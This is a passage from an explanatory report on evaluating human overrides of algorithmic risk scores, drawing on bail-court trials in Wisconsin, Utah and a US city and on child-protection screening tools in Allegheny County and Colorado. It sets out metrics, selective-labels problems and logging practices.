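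Either rate can mislead by itself. A team could get a perfect corrective rate by clearing every claim, or a harmful rate of zero by clearing none. An office might instead report the share of overrides that were right, which is 85% for Team A and 60% for Team B. Team B's share is about what it would get by clearing flags blindly, since 60% of the flags were on correct claims. An office can also keep its recorded harmful rate close to zero by never checking the claims it clears.

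### Giving way or making the same mistake

Team A still sends 310 correct claims for investigation, and the office cannot tell from the two rates whether officials deferred to the model on those claims or would have made the same mistake without it. To find out, it needs the provisional decisions described earlier. Suppose officials had provisionally judged 250 of the 310 suspicious and the other 60 correct, but then followed the model on the 60, which would be the only evidence of deference. A warning about automation bias would do little to prevent the other 250 mistakes, for which officials need better evidence or more skill.

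*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures this with relative self-reliance. Among cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, this is the share in which she kept her view. If Team A's officials had initially thought all 170 of the correct claims they cleared were sound, their score would be 170 / 230, or 74%. A companion measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which she changed her mind, among those where she was wrong at first and the model was right.

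Laboratory results on these measures may not carry over to a benefits office. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Novices took part in 20 of them, and the measures varied so much that the results are hard to compare.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that accepting a model's mistake is not always a sign of relying on it too much. In some experiments, people with a model do worse than the model alone, which suggests that they should follow it more often. Yet most of their errors come from accepting its wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less often. Guo and colleagues resolve this conflict by asking how well somebody could have done with the information available.

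Take 100 claims on which an official and the model disagree. On 60 of them all the evidence is on paper, and the model is right 80% of the time. On the other 40 the claimant has explained something by telephone, and the official is right 75% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

| How the official chooses | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 58 |
| Follows the model on the 60 paper claims only | 78 |
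| Follows it on 80 claims, including all 60 paper claims | 68 |
| Follows it on 80 claims chosen at random | about 55 |

An official who follows the model on 80 claims chosen at random gets about 23 fewer right than she could. She loses 10 because she follows it too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses the other 13 because she follows it on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the model less would recover at most the first 10. Calculating these losses requires knowing how often the official and the model are each right on each kind of claim. An experimenter can know this, but an office has to estimate it from checked cases.

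### Differences between reviewers, time and test cases

An office can compare how often its officials clear flags. If one clears 5% and her neighbour clears 40%, the outcome for claimants may depend on which official handles their case. But the manager may have given one of them harder files, or the gap may be due to chance if they handled few flags. Two officials who both tend to clear a quarter of flags will differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in twenty if each handles only 40. Officials may also differ in which error they would rather make, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out about lenient and strict judges in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts. And an official who knows that her manager is looking for outliers can protect herself by moving her clearance rate towards the average.

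Time per case can expose reviews that are too quick to be real. If officials approve recommendations in 30 seconds and the files take ten minutes to read, they are not reading the files. But a long review may only mean that an official left the file open, and an experienced official can settle an easy claim quickly. Rewarding officials for speed is worse than not measuring review time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a recommendation should not harm an official's career when managers judge staff on how many cases they finish.

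Test cases with known answers give the most direct evidence. The office puts closed or invented files into the queue, some with wrong recommendations, and counts how many of the mistakes officials catch. It must also include files with right recommendations, or officials could get full marks by overriding everything. The test needs many planted mistakes, since an official who catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Sometimes a fault creates such a test by accident, as the wrong scores did at the child-welfare hotline mentioned earlier.

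Officials may learn to recognise the planted files or warn each other about them. The tests also cover only mistakes that somebody thought of, and a paper file cannot test what an official would have learned by ringing the claimant. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems giving direct answers were associated with growing reliance, which later made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, but the finding is a good reason to repeat the tests months after training.

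### Outcomes that nobody observes

In practice, the office finds out which claims were wrong only when it investigates them, although the example has so far assumed that somebody knows. Nobody investigates the 80 wrong claims that Team B clears, so the records show 200 cleared claims and no errors. This is the selective labels problem, which random tax audits avoid.

| What the office can see | Team A | Team B |
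|---|---|---|
| Cleared, outcome unknown | 200 | 200 |
| Investigated and correct | 310 | 360 |
| Investigated and wrong | 290 | 240 |

A common workaround is to assume that the cleared claims resemble the investigated ones. If all the claims have similar scores, an analyst would use the 48% of Team A's investigated claims that were wrong to estimate that the team wrongly cleared about 97 of the 200 claims it cleared. For Team B, she would estimate 80. The careful team would look worse than the random one, even though it wrongly cleared only 30. The method fails because Team A's officials noticed things the score does not reflect, so the claims they cleared differed from those they investigated.

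Courts have the same problem with the outcomes reversed, because they can see how released defendants behave but not how detained ones would have behaved. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a trial in Utah in which only some judges' files included a risk score. Among cases decided without the score, they looked at those where the tool would have recommended release without money bail. Police rearrested 9.8% of the defendants whom judges released on those terms and 14.0% of those required to post money bail. The judges seem to have picked out the riskier people, but nobody knows how the second group would have behaved if released without money bail.

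The missing outcome also affects which overrides count as harmful. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups: those who would be rearrested only if the judge did not impose cash bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only if she did impose it, and those who would not be rearrested in either case. A tool that predicts behaviour after release gives the first two groups the same warning. A judge who ignores it allows an avoidable crime in the first group, but in the second she only forgoes bail that would not have worked.

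### Randomising who sees the score

Researchers can get around the problem of selective labels by randomly choosing the cases in which officials see the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows why this works even though many outcomes remain unobserved.

If the office assigns claims to the two teams at random, each team receives about the same unknown number of wrong claims, *w*. Team A found 290 of them and cleared the other *w* − 290, while Team B found 240 and cleared *w* − 240. *w* cancels when we subtract, so Team A cleared 50 fewer wrong claims than Team B. Since both teams cleared 200 claims, Team A also cleared 50 more correct ones. Its advantage is therefore 50 + 50*R*, or 300 units when *R* = 5, which matches the difference between 20 and −280. The same subtraction works for comparing cases with the score to cases without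 it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, in a trial that randomized whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation on cash bail. Judges went against the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they could not see it and in 24.5% when they could. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Seeing the recommendation also did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

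The design assumes that a defendant does not learn whether the judge saw the score, and that seeing it in one case does not affect the judge's next decision. The second assumption is doubtful if judges gradually learn which features the model uses, and the trial will then understate the score's influence. An office could randomise by team instead, but it would need many teams. The design also measures only the difference the score makes, not the total number of errors in each group.

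### Comparing officials who receive cases at random

Many offices already assign cases by rota. If the rota is effectively random, officials receive similar cases, and the subtraction above can show who chooses better. The comparison is easiest to interpret between officials who clear the same share of claims, because otherwise it mixes skill with leniency. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses a version of this design, comparing each bail judge with an algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

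This approach needs no experiment, but it needs many cases per official and reveals little about why some officials do better than others. It also fails where all officials make the same choice. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the usual corrections assume every case has some chance of being observed. If every official clears claimants over 80, the records contain no outcomes for them, and any estimate of how many of those claims are wrong is a guess.

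### Blind second reviews and random audits

In a blind second review, another official decides the same case without seeing the score or the first decision. This shows how much the result depends on who reviews the claim, and whether officials who see the score decide differently from those who do not. It does not show who is right, because two officials can share a bad habit, and the second may lack information the first had, such as an unrecorded phone call. The raw agreement rate makes reviewers look more consistent than they are, since two people who each clear a quarter of flags at random will agree on 62.5% of them.

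Of these designs, only the random audit of unflagged claims described earlier can estimate how many wrong claims the model missed. It doesn't cover overrides, so the office must also investigate a random sample of the flags its officials cleared. If it investigated 50 of Team A's 200 cleared claims and found 8 wrong, the total number of wrong claims among the 200 would probably be between about 15 and 55. With *R* = 5, that range runs from a gain of 110 units to a loss of 130, so the office would have to audit more claims to tell whether the overrides helped. The accuracy of either audit also depends on how well the claims are investigated.

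### Better than officials alone or better than the model alone

A public body can show that officials decide better with a model than without one, yet not know whether they decide better than the model alone. Suppose officials in the benefits office, working without a model, would choose 600 claims to investigate and find that 150 are wrong.

| | Needless investigations | Wrong claims found |
|---|---|---|
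| Officials alone (invented) | 450 | 150 |
| Model alone | 480 | 320 |
| Model with Team A | 310 | 290 |

Team A with the model makes fewer errors of both kinds than officials alone. Compared with the model alone, it carries out 170 fewer needless investigations but misses 30 more wrong claims, so it does better only if *R* is below about 5.7. An office deciding whether to buy a model should compare the first and last rows, while one that presents human review as a safeguard against the model's mistakes should compare the last two. Guo and colleagues set a stricter standard, that a person and a model together should do better than either does alone.

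Comparing a team with the model alone is harder because a trial usually contains no cases that the model decided by itself. The two teams' results still give a range. Team A found 290 wrong claims, so each batch of 800 contained at least that many. Team B found 360 correct ones, so each batch contained at most 440 wrong ones. With *R* = 5, Team A's gain over the model is therefore between −700 and 200. The true value is 20, but the office could not tell from these figures whether Team A was helping.

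In Wisconsin the limits were narrow enough to rank judges and the tool at some values of *R*. When the outcome was failure to appear in court, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges without the tool did better than the tool alone if one needless demand for bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed non-appearance, which means an *R* of about 0.6 or less. For new violent crime, judges did better at any *R* up to about 2.9. At higher values the data could not rank them, so the trial does not settle the question for someone who thinks a missed violent crime is as bad as ten needless demands for bail.

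### What to log

An outsider can repeat these analyses only if the office keeps the right records from the start.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| How each case reached the official, and a code for the official | Fair comparisons between officials |
| Score, threshold, recommendation and model version, and when the official saw them | Separating the model's influence from ordinary agreement |
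| Any provisional decision | Telling deference from a shared mistake |
| The file as it stood at the time, with notes of calls | Allowing for what the official knew |
| Final decision, time spent, and reasons for agreeing or disagreeing | Checking how officials reached both overrides and agreements |
| The outcome and how the office learned it, with "unknown" where nobody looked | Handling selective labels |
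| Which cases were tests or random audits, and their chance of selection | Scaling samples up to the whole caseload |
| The target and cost ratio in force, with dates | Scoring decisions by the goals that applied |

The Utah trial shows how complete such a record can be. Imai and colleagues were able to obtain the materials that judges saw, including the arresting officers' sworn statements, because judges made these decisions from paper files without a hearing. A benefits office whose officials telephone claimants would have to record what the officials learned from the calls. Otherwise, an analyst could mistake a well-informed override for an arbitrary one.

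An office cannot publish claimants' files, but it can run an outsider's tests on its own records and return the totals, as Amsterdam did. The outsider also does not have to accept the office's ratio for weighing missed wrong claims against needless investigations. Once audits show that Team A cleared 170 correct claims and 30 wrong ones, she can report that its review is worthwhile for anyone who thinks missing a wrong claim is less than 5.7 times as bad as investigating a correct one.

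## Evidence from courts

Researchers know more about overrides in criminal courts than in most public offices. Courts record whether released defendants return to court and whether the police arrest them again, and many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the next, since a tool that predicts better than a judge will not improve her decisions if she ignores it.

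### What the scores predict and what a judge must weigh

Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until his case is resolved, and whether he must first put up money. No court has convicted him yet, so detention is supposed to be the exception. Judges ordinarily consider the risks that he will miss a court date or commit a new crime, but the law on how to weigh them varies. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites provisions in Arizona and Iowa that direct judges to consider both risks along with other factors, and one in New York that covers only missed court dates.

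The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, estimates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime, and committing a violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the first two risks from 1 to 6 and gives a yes-or-no warning for the third. Each jurisdiction writes its own formula, with its own thresholds, for turning these results into a recommendation, so two counties could make different recommendations for the same defendant. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the formula recommends release without cash bail if both scores are 4 or lower and there is no violence warning. It recommends bail of $1,000 or more if there is a warning or either score is 6, and a smaller amount in the remaining cases.

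Pretrial risk scores leave judges many mistakes to correct. Researchers often measure these tools by the chance that a defendant who goes on to misbehave has a higher score than one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which this figure ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools ranked roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. They also warn that rearrest depends partly on how heavily the police patrol an area, and place more trust in results for missed court dates.

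### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

The most thorough study of judges' overrides, by Angelova and colleagues, examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested, so the researchers knew what the judges were supposed to aim for. Judges saw a report with risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and some information that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

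The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a hypothetical algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest scores. If a judge releases 84.5% of her defendants, for example, the algorithm also releases 84.5%. The researchers then compared how often each group of released defendants would misbehave.

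The judge's own misconduct rate is in the court records. The algorithm's is not, because judges detained some of the people it would have released, which is the selective labels problem again. Angelova and colleagues got around it by using the near-random assignment of judges. Judges on the same shift received similar defendants, but the strictest released just over 70% and the most lenient over 95%. The researchers proceeded as follows:

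1. They took all the defendants with scores below some cut-off, such as the lowest-scoring 84.5%.
2. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group that she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. For the lowest-scoring 84.5%, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%.
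4. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

If 17% of the defendants released by the judge in the example misbehaved, she did 3.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. A judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck, so the researchers adjusted for chance before counting how many judges did worse than the algorithm.

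| | Estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 78% to 100% |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 42% to 97% |
| Average rise in misconduct | 2.4 points | 1.4 to 3.4 points |

The likely ranges are two standard errors either side of the estimate. The rise of 2.4 percentage points is 15% of the average misconduct rate. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures and say that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

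The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. It depends on what the misconduct rate would be if judges released everybody, which the researchers estimate at 14.7%. Judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among them was 15.9%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, which would mean that judges detained safer people, on average, than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true rate were 15.9%, the two groups would be equally risky.

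The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm held up better. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any figure from 0% to 98%.

A city could use the algorithm's advantage in two ways. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' own release rates would prevent about 300 instances of misconduct a year, worth $2.8 million. They estimate that releasing everybody would free about 1,950 more people a year and bring them $58 million in earnings and benefits. The misconduct rate would be no higher than the judges' own, though total misconduct would rise because more people would be free. The second option has a far larger monetary benefit, but a judge has little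 reason to prefer it if the public blames them for crimes by released defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The better group included every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so a judge could be in it without outperforming the algorithm. On average, though, misconduct among the defendants this group released was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm, and among those the other judges released it was 3.5 points higher.

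The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used, such as prior arrests, but differed in how they used information it did not have. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who lived out of state or had no telephone number, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or about whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both facts did predict misconduct.

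Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that their private information helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have released safer people by following their own habits more consistently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which a model trained to predict judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did.

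Unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, the weaker judges lowered their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges barely changed theirs. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct did not detectably fall.

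The better judges demanded money less often and imposed other conditions more often. Among defendants with the same risk score, theirs were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be under supervision and 9.3 percentage points more likely to have a drug or alcohol condition. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and ability to pay. This suggests that a court could train its judges to ask about those three factors, but the conditions themselves may instead explain the better judges' results. If drug treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous.

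Neither experience nor political party predicted which judges did better. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 62 judges.

### When an override expresses another goal

A judge may override the algorithm because she has a different objective, not because she has misjudged the risk. Comparing the two at the same release rate accounts for one such difference, a preference for releasing more or fewer people. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing the 84 lowest-scoring of 100 defendants, and a strict judge overrides nine of those recommendations, releasing only the lowest-scoring 75. An algorithm set to release 75 people would have chosen the same ones, so this comparison would show no difference in accuracy. A judge does worse in the comparison only if the people she releases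 misbehave more often than the same number chosen by score.

Judges may also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who worries mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

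A concern for racial equality does not seem to explain the result either. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller gaps than it did. If judges were giving up accuracy for racial equality, the less accurate ones should have had the smaller gaps. The researchers also looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

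The method cannot rule out goals that cut across these groups. Suppose a judge can release one of two defendants, a man with a 10% risk of misconduct or a woman with a 15% risk whose children would go into care if she were detained. If the judge releases the woman, the study counts this as a harmful override by the city's own target, because the city's law does not let the judge consider the children. Many people would not call it a mistake. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge with such goals falls short of her legal duty but may still judge the risk correctly.

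The judges' results were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases. This suggests the results were not due to luck, but a judge with unusual goals would also get stable results. The judges' reaction to unrelated violent crimes is better evidence of error, since a judge's goals should not change for a few shifts because of another defendant's case. The study measures how well a judge chooses overall and cannot identify which of her overrides were wrong. Its method also works only where officials have a single, measurable goal, which excludes sentencing.

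### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The city study tests whether judges choose better than an algorithm. The two PSA trials mentioned earlier show what changes when judges see a score. In Dane County, court staff gave the judge the PSA if the case number was even and withheld it otherwise. Imai and colleagues reported on the first 1,891 cases there and ran a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table shows the share of defendants whom judges released without cash bail, calculated from the published counts.

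| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Dane County, white men | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Dane County, non-white men | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Dane County, women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Utah, everyone | 18.3% | 23.6% |

The PSA made almost no difference to the total in Dane County, though the trial could have missed a change of up to about four points. It also had no substantial effect on the gap between white and non-white defendants. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes, but Imai and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive.

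Judges agreed with the recommendation more often when they saw it, but the total did not change because the shifts in each direction nearly cancelled out. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, cases where the judge was more lenient than the PSA fell from 20.7% to 17.1%, and cases where the judge was harsher fell from 9.4% to 7.4%.

Judges did better than the PSA alone at some cost ratios, mainly because the PSA would have demanded bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judges. This study and the city study measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of Dane County cases, while judges who had not seen it demanded bail in 25%. The judges did better at low cost ratios, where releasing more people usually gives better results because fewer than a third of defendants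 missed court or were rearrested. The PSA may therefore have done worse because its threshold was strict, not because it ranked defendants badly. The city study's method would have removed the difference in strictness by holding the release rate fixed.

In Utah, the PSA recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases, while judges who had not seen its recommendation granted such release in fewer than one in five. Seeing the recommendation raised judges' rate of release without bail by 5.3 percentage points, or nearly a third, an increase too large to attribute to chance. This is consistent with Albright's finding that lenient recommendations made Kentucky judges more lenient in marginal cases.

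Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends on how bad an extra rearrest is compared with a demand for bail. Over two years, the police rearrested about 16% of defendants in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it, a difference that could easily be chance. If the estimates were exact, the PSA would have prevented 5.3 demands for bail and led to 0.8 more rearrests for every hundred defendants. The change would then be an improvement if an extra rearrest is less than about six times as bad as a demand for bail.

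### Sentencing, laboratory studies and reviews

Sentencing judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so their overrides are harder to evaluate. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to help keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* examines its use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that judges often departed from the recommendations and that the tool's influence declined over time. An offender's age, job and marital status were linked to more lenient departures, but Black offenders received longer sentences than the recommendations would suggest. A judge might be lenient with a 19-year-old because she thinks him less to blame, even if he is more likely to reoffend, but no such reason justifies a longer sentence for a Black offender.

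Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly, which is roughly the trade-off Virginia's legislators wanted. The result is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The same assumption made the careful team in the benefits office look worse than the random one.

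Angelova and colleagues cite Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), as one of the descriptive studies showing frequent overrides. It was not a randomised trial, so it provides weaker evidence of the scores' effects than the Wisconsin and Utah studies do.

Laboratory experiments can control what people see, but they leave out most of a judge's work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Green and Chen (2019) asked participants to predict reoffending, some with an algorithm's advice and some without. Participants with the advice predicted better than those without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but affected the two groups differently when the predicted risk was high. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions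 in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

The largest reported effects come from studies with the weakest designs. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower, and the odds of reoffending 15% lower, where courts used risk tools. If 40% of defendants were incarcerated before, the first reduction would bring the figure down to about 30%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, so a change in outcomes after adoption can be partly due to the rest of the reform. Lawson and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but they also found few good studies.

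Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest that judges rely on them too much. The conclusion about modest effects fits Dane County better than Utah. The conclusion about reliance is based largely on how often judges override the tools, but a judge who overrides many recommendations can still follow the wrong ones. In the city study, judges overrode 18% of recommendations, and most of the judges would have done better by following the score.

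### Judges facing election

Many American judges have to win elections, which might make them use a score more carefully. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Their data covered 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. They compared how these 17 judges' decisions changed around the vote with how the other judges' decisions changed over the same months.

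Just before the election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. This looks more like an attempt to avoid blame than a sign that they had learned to trust the algorithm, because in that case the change should have lasted. Albright also explains the Kentucky results as blame avoidance.

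Misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm recommended detention in only 20% of cases. If judges released 10 percentage points fewer of these defendants, and 30% of those newly detained would otherwise have misbehaved, misconduct across all cases would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. A fall that small would be very hard to detect in the few months before the vote, since the judges up for re-election heard about 9,500 cases over the whole period.

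The study gives better evidence about which errors elections discourage. Voters notice only the mistakes judges make by releasing people, so elections press judges to avoid these false negatives but do little to protect the people they detain needlessly.

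## Evidence from child protection

Child-protection agencies also have reason to fear false negatives. If an agency ignores a report and the child dies, newspapers will probably cover it, but needless investigations of families seldom make the news. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, expect this to lead agencies to investigate too much. Yet agencies also miss many children. In California between 2014 and 2019, most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated, according to Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025).

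### Predicting removal from home

The process begins when someone, usually a teacher, doctor or police officer with a legal duty to report, calls a hotline. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator to the family. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, staff have no more than about 15 minutes on average for each report. They know what the caller said and can look up the family's history.

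The tools in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and in the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran a trial condense a child's recorded history into a score from 1 to 20, which predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care. In Colorado, a score of 1 means a less than 0.5% chance of placement within two years, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The Colorado score uses nothing from the caller's new report, so a child with no recorded history can get a low score even when the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A child with a long history can score 20 even when the caller has described nothing that the law counts as abuse.

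Removal from home is a contested prediction target because it is a decision by the authorities, not an observation of harm. If they have removed some groups' children too readily, a model trained on those removals will give such children higher scores. Grimon and Mills defend removal as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's records. They also show that the Colorado score predicted hospital visits linked to maltreatment, which its developers had not used to build it. But a child at high risk will not necessarily benefit from another investigation. The county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

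Allegheny County's first model, introduced in August 2016, predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped the second target in December 2018, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). It did so because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). For example, a hostile neighbour can report a family five times.

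### The fault in Allegheny County's scores

While the first model was in use, a database fault returned zeros for some facts about families, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed researchers to study an error that would have been unethical to introduce deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the score staff saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some made before the tool was introduced.

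The test compares cases for which staff saw the same score, although the score was right for some and too low for others. If staff had relied on the score alone, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

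A score of 18 or more for removal risk also produced a "mandatory" label, so staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They still left 34% of the labelled cases uninvestigated. Where the label appeared only because of the fault, they left 43% uninvestigated, which is the corrective override rate if the recalculated score is treated as correct. Staff investigated cases whose recalculated score warranted the label at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They did less well when scores were too high, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected for these errors outside the top band.

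The figures cannot show whether staff noticed that a score was wrong or paid it little attention. Staff who ignored every score would also have followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, because they already tended to investigate riskier cases before the tool arrived. But staff did not ignore the tool entirely, since the share of cases deserving a "mandatory" label that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. Because nobody recorded provisional decisions, the study cannot establish how staff reached their view in any one case.

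This fault was also unusually easy to work around. Staff could look in the family's records for the history that the model had wrongly received as zeros, and they had learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped but could not test either, and they ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. Staff would find it much harder to catch an error in the records themselves or a poor choice of outcome for the model to predict.

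Some of the recalculated scores also included facts that entered the records after the decision, such as a change in who was the suspected abuser. An investigation could produce such facts and raise the recalculated score, making the worker who ordered the investigation look more perceptive than she was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes to the records affected scores much less than the fault did.

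### Racial gaps with and without the tool

In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that workers there reduced racial disparity compared with the tool. These findings are compatible because their baselines differ. Workers using the tool may produce smaller disparities than either the workers or the tool would alone.

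The second comparison is limited because the county never let the tool decide alone, so researchers have to assume what rule it would have followed. A smaller gap in investigation rates also doesn't show that workers chose the right children. They could narrow the gap by investigating more white families without good reason or by leaving Black children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues do examine error rates and conclude that the tool probably made both Black and white children better off. Two of the three helped develop the tool, so independent replication would be useful. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an earlier, shorter period and found no significant change in racial disparities.

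### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested the effect of a score more directly, in a randomized trial covering 4,681 children. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers in the Colorado county met on weekday mornings, read out each report, and talked until they agreed whether to investigate. They could look up the score for a random set of households, while the same screen showed no score for the rest. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Consulting the score was optional, but the teams' notes show that they did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

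To avoid judging the agency by its own records, the researchers used hospital records from the whole state.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Combined index of harm | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
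| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

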